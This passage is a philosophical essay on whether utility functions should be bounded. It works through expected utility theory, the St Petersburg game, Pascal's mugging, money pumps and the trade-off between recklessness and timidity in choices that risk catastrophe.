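# Bounded Utility Functions and Catastrophic Risk

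## Expected utility, total welfare and the idea of an upper bound

In decision theory, a utility function gives each possible outcome a number, and risky options are ranked by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. The function is bounded above if no outcome can get more than some fixed number, and bounded below if no outcome can get less than some fixed number. Philosophers have been interested in upper bounds mainly because, without one, a tiny chance of a large enough good outranks any certain good. An upper bound also limits how large a risk of catastrophe a bigger potential gain can justify.

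Suppose a civilisation has two options. If it waits, it gets a good future for certain. If it acts, it has some chance of a future with ten times as many people living equally good lives, and otherwise it goes extinct. The chance of success needed to make acting the better option depends on how much better the larger future is considered to be. Take the difference in value between extinction and the good future as one unit. If the larger future is ten units better than extinction, acting is better whenever the chance of success exceeds 10 per cent. The chance must exceed 50 per cent if the larger future is two units better than extinction, 80 per cent if it is 1.25 units better, and about 99 per cent if it is 1.01 units better.

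The risk cutoff is the highest probability of catastrophe at which the risky option still ranks at least as high as the safe one. If the larger future scores k units above extinction, the cutoff is 1 − 1/k, so the four scores give cutoffs of 90, 50, 20 and about 1 per cent. Two people who agree on every head count and probability could therefore have very different cutoffs if they score the outcomes differently.

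### Prospects and expected utility

Waiting and acting are both prospects: sets of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A sure thing is a prospect with one outcome. The philosophers Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe the usual way of finding a prospect's expected value: list its possible outcomes, multiply the probability of each by its value, and add up the results. Expected utility theory uses the same arithmetic with utility in place of value. For a prospect X that leads to outcomes x₁, x₂, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ,

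EU(X) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ),

and one prospect ranks above another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Give extinction a utility of 0 and the good future a utility of 1, and let acting succeed with probability 0.4:

- Waiting: 1 × 1 = 1
- Acting, if the larger future has utility 10: 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 0 = 4
- Acting, if the larger future has utility 2: 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8

The probabilities in the formula may be objective chances, someone's degrees of belief, or the degrees of belief that the evidence warrants, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes. A one-off event such as extinction has no record of past frequencies, so one of the last two interpretations is the natural one.

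### Welfare, value and utility

The classical utilitarians Bentham, Mill and Sidgwick used "utility" to mean pleasure or happiness. Most decision theorists now use it to mean a measure of preference, and the philosopher John Broome uses it to mean a measure of how good things objectively are. To avoid confusion, this section uses three separate terms. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it, on a scale where 0 is a life neither good nor bad. Value is how good an outcome is overall, on a scale where the sizes of differences can be compared. Utility is the number whose probability-weighted average ranks prospects, and it may or may not equal value.

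In the example, the larger future contains ten times the welfare of the smaller one. Someone could still give it a utility of 2 for either of two reasons. They might think the larger future is only twice as good, because value rises more slowly than total welfare. Or they might think it is ten times as good, but that a chance of getting it should not be weighted in proportion to its value. Beckstead and Thomas call the second attitude "pure" risk aversion, meaning aversion to risk in value itself and not just in the quantity of some good.

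Both reasons lead to the same risk cutoff, but they face different objections. If value levels off, an extra happy life must add less value when many happy lives already exist. Kosonen (2022) finds this odd in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. If only utility levels off, such strong risk aversion needs a justification, and Beckstead and Thomas think the degree required is too extreme to be plausible.

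Broome's position challenges the distinction between an upper bound on utility and an upper bound on value. He holds that "how much better?" is at best ambiguous until we say how goods trade off against chances, and that expected value theory can define how much better one outcome is than another. On that view, an upper bound on utility is an upper bound on value. Keeping the two separate requires a way to measure differences in goodness without gambles.

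*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) discusses several ways to measure welfare. One is to ask how many years in a middling state are as good as one year in a good state, but this assumes that the welfare of a life is the sum of the welfare of its years. Another is to ask how many people with a small benefit balance one person with a large benefit, but this assumes that welfare adds up across people, which utilitarians have to defend. The method that assumes least is to compare changes from one outcome to another. If moving from a neutral outcome to x is as good as moving from x to a good outcome, then x lies halfway between them. The same method would work for overall value. If such comparisons make sense, value has a scale that is independent of attitudes to risk, and pure risk aversion remains a coherent position.

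### What a utility scale measures

Calculating expected utility requires more than a ranking of outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. From best to worst, the outcomes are staying dry without the umbrella, carrying it, and getting wet. If their utilities are 10, 5 and 0, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If they are 8, 4 and 2, the expected utilities are 4 and 4.4. Both sets of utilities rank the outcomes the same way, but the first favours taking the umbrella and the second favours leaving it.

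The numbers must therefore reflect the sizes of gaps, so the scale is cardinal rather than ordinal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains how gambles can measure these gaps. Suppose someone prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This person is offered a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until the lottery is exactly as attractive as Bangkok. If that happens at 3/4, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Bangkok then gets 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5.

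The choice between those two scales is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number and then adding the same constant never changes which prospect has the higher expected utility. It does change ratios of utilities, so it means nothing that Bangkok has 75 per cent of Cardiff's utility on the first scale and 80 per cent on the second. Ratios of differences do not change. The step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff on both scales (0.75 against 0.25, and 3 against 1). The "ten times" and "twice" in the opening choice were also ratios of differences, since they compared the gap between extinction and the larger future with the gap between extinction and the smaller one. They were therefore substantive claims, although putting extinction at 0 was only a convenience.

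Welfare allows less freedom because, as Kosonen points out, adding it up across populations of different sizes requires a meaningful zero. Ten people at welfare 5 have a total of 50, and six people at welfare 8 have 48. Subtracting 1 from everyone's number changes the totals to 40 and 42, which reverses their order. Totals also need a common unit for different people. The holiday method does not provide one, since two travellers could have identical rankings even if one loves Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option.

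### The four axioms

The holiday method presupposes that people should rank lotteries by expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern derived that rule from conditions on the ranking itself. In plain words, their four axioms are:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
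- Independence: if A is better than B, then mixing the same chance of some third prospect into both leaves the first mixture better.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between A and C is worse than B.

A ranking of lotteries over a finite set of outcomes satisfies all four conditions if and only if some utility function represents it by expected utility, and that function is unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. The utilities follow from the ranking and need not be assumed beforehand.

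Each axiom has critics. Defenders of transitivity argue that violating it leads to a sure loss. Someone who finds B at least as good as A, C at least as good as B, and yet A better than C will trade A for B, B for C, and then pay to get A back. Continuity matters most for catastrophe. In the opening choice, it implies that some chance of extinction is low enough to accept for the larger future and some chance is high enough to refuse, so the risk cutoff lies strictly between 0 and 100 per cent. Many people feel that no probability of death is worth ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the same people would cross a street, at some risk of death, to pick up a ten-dollar bill. One may doubt that extinction is comparable, but a bounded utility function does not support refusing every risk of it, because it gives extinction a finite utility like any other outcome.

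When there are finitely many outcomes, the four axioms don't determine the shape of the utility function, including whether it levels off. Whether it does matters more for prospects with infinitely many possible payoffs, such as the St Petersburg game, a series of coin tosses with infinite expected winnings.

### Risk aversion without a ceiling

The most familiar shape is concave, with utility always rising as the good increases, but by less with each further unit. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that money works this way. He thought that a rich man, but not a pauper, has reason to pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000. This shape produces risk aversion in the ordinary sense, which is a preference for a sure amount over a gamble with the same average amount. For instance, it is risk-averse to prefer saving ten lives for certain over an even chance of saving nine or eleven.

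Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use the square root as an example of a concave function. With this function, a guaranteed four units of welfare has a utility of 2, while an even chance of eight units or none has an expected utility of about 1.41. If utility is linear in welfare, the two options have the same expected utility.

A square-root utility function implies caution about risk but has no upper bound. In the opening choice, the tenfold future would have a utility of about 3.16, which lowers the cutoff from 90 per cent to 68 per cent. A hundredfold future would have a utility of 10, which returns the cutoff to 90 per cent, and larger futures would bring it arbitrarily close to 100 per cent. A utility function is bounded only if the contribution of each further unit shrinks fast enough that the total never exceeds some finite limit.

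### Total utilitarianism with a bounded function

Total utilitarianism is the view that one outcome is better than another exactly when its sum of welfare is greater. It applies to populations of any size, so adding a life with positive welfare improves the world if everyone else's welfare stays the same. The view's best-known problem is the Repugnant Conclusion, Derek Parfit's name for the implication that, for any population of ten billion excellent lives, some much larger population of lives barely worth living would be better. Kosonen still thinks a series of impossibility theorems favours the view, because the ways of avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion lead to worse conclusions.

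So defined, total utilitarianism ranks outcomes but not prospects. Many utilitarians add that helping a thousand people improves the world a thousand times as much as helping one, and then rank prospects by expected total welfare, which has no upper limit. Bounded total utilitarianism instead adds up the welfare in each possible outcome, applies an increasing, bounded function f to the total, and then takes the probability-weighted average. Applying f after averaging would rank prospects just as expected total welfare does, because an increasing function preserves order.

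Picture a graph with total welfare along the bottom, counted from now on in units of the good future, and utility up the side. Draw a straight line through the origin that rises one unit for every unit of welfare. Then draw a curve that starts at the same point, meets the line again at welfare 1, and from there bends away beneath it towards a ceiling at 2, with each further unit of welfare closing half of the remaining gap. The curve stands at 1.5 for welfare 2, at 1.75 for welfare 3, and at about 1.998 for welfare 10. (The formula is f(W) = 2 − 2 × 2^(−W), one of many that would do.)

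A linear utility function and a bounded one that approaches its limit without reaching it both always increase with total welfare. They therefore rank outcomes in the same order when there is no risk, and both imply the Repugnant Conclusion. A function that reaches its upper bound and then stays flat would not fully preserve this order, because it would assign equal utility to some outcomes that total utilitarianism ranks differently.

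A prospect with two possible outcomes lies on the straight segment connecting them on the graph. Acting with a 40 per cent chance of success lies 40 per cent of the way from extinction to the tenfold future. If utility follows the straight line, that point has a height of 4, so acting is better than waiting, which has a height of 1. If utility follows the curve, the point's height is about 0.8, so waiting is better. A larger prize would not change this, because even a future a million times the size of the good one has a utility of no more than 2 on the curve. The utility of acting therefore stays at or below 0.8, and the risk cutoff cannot exceed 50 per cent. More generally, if the ceiling is M units above extinction and the good future is at 1, the cutoff cannot exceed 1 − 1/M. Under the straight line, it approaches 100 per cent as the prize grows.

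A catastrophe is an outcome that removes most of what could have been gained. Extinction is the standard case, and a permanent collapse that left only a hundredth of the good future would be another. Strictly, the definition also covers a civilisation that waits forever and so forgoes nine tenths of the welfare within its reach. How bad that is compared with extinction depends on the utility function. On the straight line, missing the tenfold future is a loss of nine units and extinction is a loss of ten, so the two are nearly equal. On the curve, the losses are about one unit and about two.

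## Deciding whether utility should be bounded

Utility functions that rise in a straight line and those that level off both have implications that most people dislike. Beckstead and Thomas illustrate this with a story. God gives a dying person a ticket good for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket good for ten years, which works with probability 0.999. The person accepts, and the devil then offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and the probability by 0.999. The person makes 50,000 trades in an hour and dies that night.

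| Trades made | Happy years on the ticket | Probability that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | 0.00005 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 10^−21 |

Each ticket seems better than the one before it, since it offers ten times as much life for a tiny extra risk. But together, the trades exchange a certain year of life for almost certain death, so the last ticket does not seem better than the first.

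### Reckless, timid or non-transitive

Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory of how to rank prospects has at least one of three unattractive features.

- Recklessness: for any finite payoff, however good, and any positive probability, however small, some larger finite payoff with that probability is better than the original payoff for certain.
- Timidity: however strictly we define a "slight" fall in probability, there is some payoff x and some slight fall from p to q such that x with probability p is at least as good as any finite payoff with probability q.
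- Non-transitivity: some prospect A is better than B, and B is better than C, but A is not better than C.

The proof uses the devil's method, starting with a payoff that is certain. If the theory is not timid, a large enough increase in the payoff can always make up for a slight fall in its probability. Repeating this exchange can make the probability as low as you like, and each prospect in the series is better than the one before it. If "better than" is transitive, the last prospect is better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

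If the theory is not timid, a finite number of slight falls is always enough to take the series below a given probability, such as 50 per cent. The falls don't have to get smaller and smaller so that the series approaches 50 per cent without ever crossing it, because every probability has some interval around it that counts as close. Once the series is near 50 per cent, one slight fall can reach it and another can go below it.

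The proof doesn't depend on the exact numbers in the story or on the kind of good, which could be lives saved or happy people created. It also doesn't use expected utility, so it applies equally to the rules that keep utility unbounded and handle small probabilities in some other way.

### How the choice becomes one about a bound

Rankings in expected utility theory are transitive, which leaves recklessness and timidity as the options. If the outcome in which the ticket fails has a utility of 0, a payoff y with probability p has an expected utility of p × u(y). This is higher than the utility of getting x for certain whenever u(y) is greater than u(x)/p. If utility has no upper bound, some y meets that condition however small p is, so the theory is reckless. If no utility exceeds M, then p × u(y) is at most p × M. Once p is below u(x)/M, no payoff is large enough to make the gamble better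 than x, so the theory is not reckless.

An upper bound on utility also makes the theory timid. If a payoff x has a utility of at least 99.9 per cent of the least upper bound, lowering its probability by 0.1 per cent loses at least as much expected utility as any increase in the payoff could add. The same is true of smaller reductions in probability if the utility of x is close enough to the bound. If utility has no upper bound, there is no such x. So, for someone who ranks prospects by expected utility, timidity is equivalent to utility being bounded above, and recklessness to its being unbounded above.

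If utility is proportional to years of happy life, each of the devil's trades multiplies expected utility by 9.99, and the final ticket has an expected value of about 10^49,978 years. Suppose instead that the tickets pay in good futures and utility follows the curve from the previous section, which has a ceiling at 2. The first trade then raises expected utility from 1 to 1.99605, and the second would lower it to 1.99600, so it is best to stop after one trade. With a higher ceiling, it would be best to make more trades, but with any bounded function it is best to stop at some point, because the probability of winning keeps falling and utility cannot rise past the ceiling.

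Many philosophers call recklessness "fanaticism". Russell's *On two arguments for fanaticism* defines it for good outcomes and also for bad ones, where it means that for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is worse. This section deals only with the upper bound.

### The St Petersburg game

The oldest argument against unbounded utility comes from a game that Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The player gets $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 if it happens on the second, $8 on the third, and $2ⁿ on the nth. The expected payout is

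½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. Yet people rarely offer more than $10 to play, according to Peters (2010), in *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox*.

Gabriel Cramer replied in 1728 that the world doesn't contain enough money to pay the larger prizes. In Peters's version, where prizes start at $1, capping them at about a billion dollars cuts the expected payout from infinity to $15. Another reply uses a concave utility function for money. Cramer suggested the square root and Daniel Bernoulli the logarithm. If prizes start at $2 and the player has no other money, the game is worth the same as about $5.83 for certain on Cramer's function and $4 on Bernoulli's.

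These functions give the original game a finite expected utility, but the mathematician Karl Menger argued in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back. If utility is the square root of money, prizes of 4ⁿ dollars have utilities of 2, 4, 8 and so on. If utility is the logarithm, the prizes can grow as the exponential of an exponential. For any unbounded function, there is some outcome with a utility of at least 2, another with at least 4, another with at least 8, and so on, and a game that gives the nth of these a chance of 1/2ⁿ has infinite expected utility. A bound rules out all such games, because an average of utilities below M cannot exceed M. On the curve with a ceiling at 2, a game that paid 2, 4, 8, … good futures would be worth as much as about 2.8 good futures for certain.

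Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, reject Menger's argument, objecting that he left out the price of the ticket. Under logarithmic utility, having no money has a utility of minus infinity, so a player would never pay more than their current wealth plus the smallest prize, however fast the other prizes grow. They add that money and all other physical quantities are finite, so the utility function itself doesn't need to be bounded.

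The point about price is correct, but it only limits what a player would pay. Someone given a free ticket still holds a prospect with infinite expected utility, which is enough to cause the difficulties below. The point about physical limits works for anyone who is certain that outcomes have some maximum size, because the possible outcomes then have a highest utility under any utility function. Someone who is confident but not certain of a maximum could still give small positive probabilities to larger and larger outcomes, and the expected utility could then be infinite, as it is in the game.

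### A prospect better than each of its outcomes

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows that the problem with infinite expected utility lies in the preferences themselves, not just in the awkward number. Its example is Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount. She prefers one option to another when the first is sure to turn out at least as well and might turn out better.

A shortened St Petersburg game pays nothing if the first n tosses all land tails. Its expected payout is n dollars. The full game never pays less than the shortened one and might pay more, so Lin values it at more than n dollars. This is true for every n, so she prefers the ticket to any finite sum. But the ticket is certain to pay a finite sum, so she prefers it to every outcome it could lead to.

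Adding infinite numbers to the utility scale, so that the ticket can have an infinite value, doesn't rescue unbounded utility. Suppose Lin owned something worth more than every finite amount of money, such as a priceless painting. Keeping the painting would certainly turn out better than swapping it for the ticket, so the ticket is worth less than the painting. No outcome, real or invented, has exactly the value of the ticket.

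Lin's preferences break a rule that Beckstead and Thomas call prospect-outcome dominance, under which A is better than B if A is better than every possible outcome of B. Suppose there are two separate St Petersburg games with the same prizes. The first game is better than any possible result of the second, so the first game should be better than the second. By the same reasoning, the second should be better than the first.

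They also show that the problem affects every reckless theory, whether or not it uses expected utility. For any payoff x₀, recklessness implies that there is a payoff x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of x₁ is better than x₀ for certain, then a payoff x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of x₂ is better than x₁ for certain, and so on. A single prospect can then give a 1/2 chance of x₁, a 1/4 chance of x₂, a 1/8 chance of x₃, and so on. For every n, this prospect is at least as good as a 1/2ⁿ chance of xₙ with nothing otherwise, which is better than xₙ₋₁ for certain. So the prospect is better than each of its outcomes. To avoid this result, a reckless theory would have to reject the principle that a prospect is at least as good as another if it is certain to turn out at least as well, which is even harder to deny.

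### Paying to avoid a free choice

Russell and Isaacs turn the same preferences into a money pump, a series of choices that leaves someone worse off than they needed to be. Lin has a St Petersburg ticket, A, and a trader has another, B, with the same prizes and probabilities but a different coin. The trader is on the way to meet Lin, who can pay $50 to prevent the meeting. If they meet, the trader will first tell her how much A pays. Then she can keep A or pay $100 to swap it for B.

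Lin knows that A's payout will turn out to be some finite sum, such as $16 or $16 million. Ticket B, whose result she won't know, will then look better than that sum even after she subtracts $100, so she will swap if they meet. To her now, the meeting amounts to having B minus $100. Because the two tickets have identical chances, that is worse than A minus $50, so she pays the $50.

But she could have gone to the meeting, listened, and kept A without paying. She would then have been $50 richer however the coins landed. She paid to avoid free information because she knew how she would react to it.

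One possible reply is that Lin should decide in advance to keep A and stick to her decision. Another is that rationality only governs single choices, so a bad sequence doesn't show that any of the choices was irrational. Russell and Isaacs answer that these replies would also undermine money pumps of the same form that philosophers use to defend the independence axiom against people who violate it in ordinary gambles with a few outcomes. Accepting the replies would therefore mean giving up one of the best arguments for expected utility theory.

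Lin violates an infinite version of a familiar principle. If the possibilities are divided into a list of cases, and B is at least as good as A given each case and better given at least one with positive probability, then B is better than A. The decision theorist Leonard Savage used a principle of this kind for finite lists and called it the sure-thing principle. Lin's preferences satisfy it for every finite list but not for infinite ones. Someone who maximises the expected value of a bounded utility function satisfies both versions.

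This is a stronger argument for a bound than the mere fact that some games have infinite expected utility, because it relies on the same standard of rationality that supports expected utility. Anyone not persuaded by money-pump arguments has less reason to accept it, but also less reason to rank prospects by expected utility at all.

### Pascal's mugging and the long run

Lin's difficulties arise only for prospects with infinitely many possible outcomes, but Pascal's mugging arises with just two. Nick Bostrom published the case in 2009 after informal discussions among Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In Kosonen's version, a stranger offers to use magic to give you a thousand quadrillion (10^18) happy days in the Seventh Dimension for a small amount of money. If the money is worth one happy day to you and utility is proportional to happy days, you should pay unless you think the chance that the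 stranger is honest is below one in 10^18, and if you refuse, the stranger can offer more happy days.

Raising the offer only works if your confidence in the stranger falls more slowly than the promised reward rises. If you think a promise of ten times as many days is a hundred times less likely to be kept, larger offers become less attractive. But expected utility theory doesn't guarantee that your confidence will fall this quickly.

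Bounding utility lets you refuse the stranger's offer only if the bound is low enough. If the best possible outcome is worth a million happy days, you can refuse whenever you think the chance that the stranger is honest is below one in a million. If it is worth 10^30 happy days, you may still have to accept the original offer. Kosonen notes that in such cases a utility function with a very high bound leads to the same choices as an unbounded one.

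Kosonen uses a longer story to test whether paying can be defended on the grounds that maximising expected utility works well in the long run. The reasoning behind this defence is that over many gambles, the average result is very likely to be close to the expected one. In the story, Satan offers humanity a toss of a biased coin every fifty years. Heads brings a thousand googolplex happy planets (a googolplex is 10 raised to the power 10^100), and tails brings fifty years of agony for everyone on Earth. Even if people accept all 20 million offers, their chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex. Accepting has the higher expected utility if utility is proportional to happy lives. But refusing every offer is overwhelmingly likely to turn out better in the long run, so the long-run argument supports refusal.

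*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises a more personal version of the objection, from the economist Robert Aumann. If utility is unbounded, then for any chance of winning, however small, some prize is so good that one should give up a long and happy life for that chance. Aumann thought no prize was that good.

Such reactions may be unreliable, because people are bad at responding to large numbers. Russell and Isaacs cite an experiment in which one group would pay no more to save 20,000 birds than another group would pay to save 2,000. Someone who can't feel the difference between those numbers probably can't feel the difference between a million happy days and 10^18 of them either. So I would not rest the case for a bound on the mugging alone. The money pump does not depend on feelings about large numbers.

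### From recklessness to infinite payoffs

The payoffs so far have all been finite. Beckstead and Thomas argue that a reckless theory also leads to what they call infinity obsession, the view that any positive chance of an infinite payoff is better than any guaranteed finite payoff. An infinite payoff might be an endless happy life, as in Pascal's argument for believing in God.

By recklessness, there is some finite number of happy years such that a one-in-a-trillion chance of living that long is better than a thousand happy years for certain. The same chance of living happily forever is at least as good as that, so by transitivity it is also better than the thousand years. The same steps work for any other probability and any other finite payoff.

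The obsession with infinite payoffs gets worse if we also assume that when A is at least as good as B if some claim is true, and better than B if it is false, A should be better overall. Given this principle, the slightest increase in the probability of an infinite payoff outweighs every finite consideration, and finite goods could only break ties.

In practice this might change fewer decisions than one would expect. A flourishing, long-lasting civilisation is probably also the one best placed to find infinite payoffs, if they exist, so aiming for either could lead to similar actions today. The reasons for those actions would still be strange. For example, the main reason not to smoke would be that you might live long enough for someone to discover how to give you infinite value, and lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

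The two aims could also require different actions. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who have reached the limits of technology and are almost certain that infinite payoffs are impossible. They can use their resources to build an excellent finite utopia or to keep looking for an infinite payoff. If they are obsessed with infinity, they will devote nearly everything to the search and continue until they are certain that no infinite payoff is possible. A bounded function avoids this if it also gives infinite payoffs a finite utility, because a small enough chance of one is then worth less than the utopia.

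### Which axioms force a bound

Some authors present boundedness as a theorem of expected utility theory. Kosonen, for example, writes that the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms imply a bounded utility function. Whether they do depends on which prospects the axioms cover.

The axioms do not imply a bound if every prospect has finitely many possible outcomes, because total welfare can then serve as the utility function. Every such prospect has a finite expected total welfare, and ranking prospects by this value satisfies all four axioms. There can be infinitely many possible outcomes overall, with no best one, as long as each prospect contains finitely many. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked with prospects of this kind.

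The situation changes if the axioms cover every prospect that we can build from an infinite list of outcomes, and if a prospect that is sure to turn out at least as well as another, and might turn out better, always ranks higher. Let A be a St Petersburg game in units of utility, and let x be a finite payoff that is better than nothing. Since A is better than x, continuity requires that some positive chance of A, with nothing otherwise, be worse than x. No chance is small enough, because for any positive probability q, a chance q of playing A is better than a chance q of playing the game shortened to n tosses. The shortened gamble has an expected utility of q × n, which exceeds the utility of x when n is large enough. So either utility is bounded or we must give up continuity. Beckstead and Thomas trace this observation back at least to Kenneth Arrow in 1965.

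Savage's system, published in 1954, does force a bound. It starts from possible states of the world and treats an option, or "act", as a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. Pawitan and Lee (2021), in *On rereading Savage*, suggest thinking of an act as a bet, such as one that pays $100 if horse A wins and nothing if another horse does. Savage derived both probabilities and utilities from preferences among acts, using seven axioms. The bound comes from parts of the system other than his main theorem, which, as *Great Expectations. Part I* points out, concerns acts with finitely many outcomes and essentially reduces the problem to the one von Neumann and Morgenstern had solved.

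Cassese (2023), in *Subjective Expected Utility and Psychological Gambles*, identifies two features of Savage's system that together force utility to be bounded. One can divide the states into infinitely many events that each have positive probability, and every function from states to outcomes counts as an act. If utility were unbounded, one could choose, for each event with probability pᵢ, an outcome with utility at least 1/pᵢ. Each event would then add at least 1 to the expected utility, making the total infinite. This function counts as an act, so it must be ranked, but Savage's axioms rule out acts with infinite expected utility. Peter Fishburn proved the result in a later book, and Savage seems not to have noticed it when he chose the axioms.

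Utility must also be bounded in Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann's system, where acts lead to lotteries with known probabilities, if there are infinitely many states. Cassese again traces the bound to the assumption that every possible combination is available for choice. If fewer acts are available, the bound can disappear.

A theory can allow some prospects with infinitely many outcomes without requiring utility to be bounded. Fishburn's *Unbounded Expected Utility* (1975) gives axioms that cover some of these prospects and permit unbounded utility, provided that every prospect covered has a finite expected utility. The Jeffrey–Bolker system also permits unbounded utility, because it includes only the prospects that the agent's world contains, and nobody can construct new ones at will.

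*Utility need not be bounded*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, concludes that Savage's theorem reveals a flaw in his axioms. It compares expected utility to the area under a curve. Some functions, such as the sine function over the whole number line, have no total area, and mathematicians accept this without concluding that the number line must be finite. Similarly, a theory of choice could leave the worst-behaved infinite games unranked. A commenter objected that people can give such games some probability and have preferences about them, so leaving them out makes the problem too easy. The author replied that Savage's axioms exclude even more, since they rule out all unbounded preferences.

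I agree with the author that the theorem is not an independent reason to accept a bound. It shows that three things cannot all be true: utility is unbounded, the theory ranks every prospect we can describe, and the ranking satisfies the usual axioms. Someone who denies that the theory ranks every prospect needs a reason for treating the St Petersburg game differently from a version limited to a million tosses, which every theory can rank.

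Russell and Isaacs show that someone who gives up continuity can also avoid Lin's problems without a bounded utility function in the usual sense. They imagine a person for whom any increase in the chance of going to the aquarium matters more than any change in the chance of going to the park. Ordinary numbers can't represent her preferences, but pairs of them can, if we compare the aquarium numbers first and use the park numbers to break ties. In general, their argument requires each outcome to have a possibly infinite list of bounded numbers, compared in order of priority. For anyone who keeps continuity, the list reduces to a single bounded number.

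### The case against a bound

Anyone with a bounded utility function eventually refuses one of the devil's trades, although each offers ten times the payoff with a 0.1 per cent lower chance of getting it. A defender can say that the payoff was already enormous by then, so even a slightly lower chance of it is a serious loss. Beckstead and Thomas reply with a case in which the payoff is unlikely to begin with and the possible loss is much less likely than the possible gain.

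Suppose a raffle has a 0.1 chance of drawing a golden ticket, and a machine saves 1,000 lives if the ticket is drawn. An engineer offers to adjust the machine so that it saves 10,000 lives when it works, but it would fail 1 per cent of the time and then save 999. The adjustment seems much better, because even a failure means saving only one fewer life than before.

After a second adjustment, the machine saves 100,000 lives if it works and 998 if it fails, which again seems better. After 1,000 adjustments, it saves 10^1,003 lives if it works and none if it fails, so the prospect is now a 0.099 chance of saving 10^1,003 lives. If every adjustment was an improvement, then by transitivity this is better than the original 0.1 chance of saving 1,000.

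A function that gives 1,000 lives at least 99 per cent of the highest possible utility cannot rank every adjustment as an improvement. For instance, suppose that saving x lives has a utility of x/(x + 10), which approaches 1 as x grows. This function ranks the first five adjustments as improvements, but not the sixth. It assigns a higher expected utility to a machine that saves 100 million lives when it works and 995 when it fails than to one that saves a billion when it works and 994 when it fails.

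Hardly anyone would choose such a low ceiling for saving lives, but a higher one only moves the problem to larger numbers. On the curve from the previous section, a 0.1 chance of seven good futures is better than a 0.099 chance of any number of them. The same argument therefore applies, starting with seven good futures and with smaller losses in case of failure. Some people may find refusing the adjustment easier to accept at that size. But at every size, the reason for making each adjustment is that a much larger gain is 99 times as likely as a tiny loss.

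Other examples concern a single life. The philosopher Vann McGee argued that, if your utility is bounded, you should give up a thousand years of utter happiness for a Snickers bar today, provided those years start far enough in the future. Russell and Isaacs point out that this assumes the Snickers bar adds the same utility however long and happy your life will be. If it adds less to a very good life, the conclusion doesn't follow.

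Russell and Isaacs find another case, from Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, harder to answer. Methuselah says he would prefer any positive probability of extra life to $1 for certain, provided it offered enough extra years. This seems sensible, but only an unbounded function can represent it. With a bounded function, there is always some probability below which no extension of life is worth a dollar. If the ceiling is worth a trillion times as much as the dollar, that probability is one in a trillion. This makes the bounded view sound less absurd than Methuselah's declaration does. Russell and Isaacs remain unsure what to conclude, because the same preferences would make Methuselah give up any guaranteed lifespan to play a St Petersburg game.

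Another objection to a bound is that it can make the ranking of two options depend on distant events that neither affects, which violates separability. A bound also produces extreme risk aversion near the upper limit.

### What each side must accept

Someone who accepts unbounded utility must be willing to give up any good future for a gamble that will almost certainly fail, if its unlikely success would be good enough. They must also accept that a prospect can be better than every outcome it could lead to, or stop ranking some prospects that are easy to describe. If they rank those prospects by the usual rules, they will sometimes give something up to avoid learning something useful. And unless they treat infinite payoffs as a special case, even the smallest chance of one will outweigh their reasons for doing anything else.

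Someone who accepts a bound must turn down some enormous improvements to avoid tiny losses that are far less likely. A bound also doesn't make every long shot unattractive. If it is high, paying Pascal's mugger can still have the higher expected utility, but lowering it makes the refusals start sooner. One can reject both positions by denying transitivity, but that exposes one to the sure losses described in the previous section. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to deny transitivity, though they think the difficulties of the other two positions are a fair reason to take denying it more seriously.

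Uncertainty about which side is right makes a bound harder to maintain. Suppose someone gives some probability to a theory with bounded utility and some to a theory with unbounded utility, and treats this uncertainty like any other, by maximising expected utility. Suppose they also prefer A to B whenever every theory they take seriously ranks A at least as high as B and at least one ranks it higher. Beckstead and Thomas use a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to show that this person's utility function must be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with a positive weight on each. The sum of a bounded function and an unbounded one is unbounded, so even a one-in-a-million credence in unbounded total utilitarianism would make the person reckless.

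To keep a bound, they would have to handle moral uncertainty differently. They could follow only the theory they find most probable, as Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman propose. A person 51 per cent confident in a bounded theory would then refuse the devil's later trades, but at 49 per cent, with the rest of their confidence in an unbounded theory, they would accept all 50,000.

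## Ranking options without a bound

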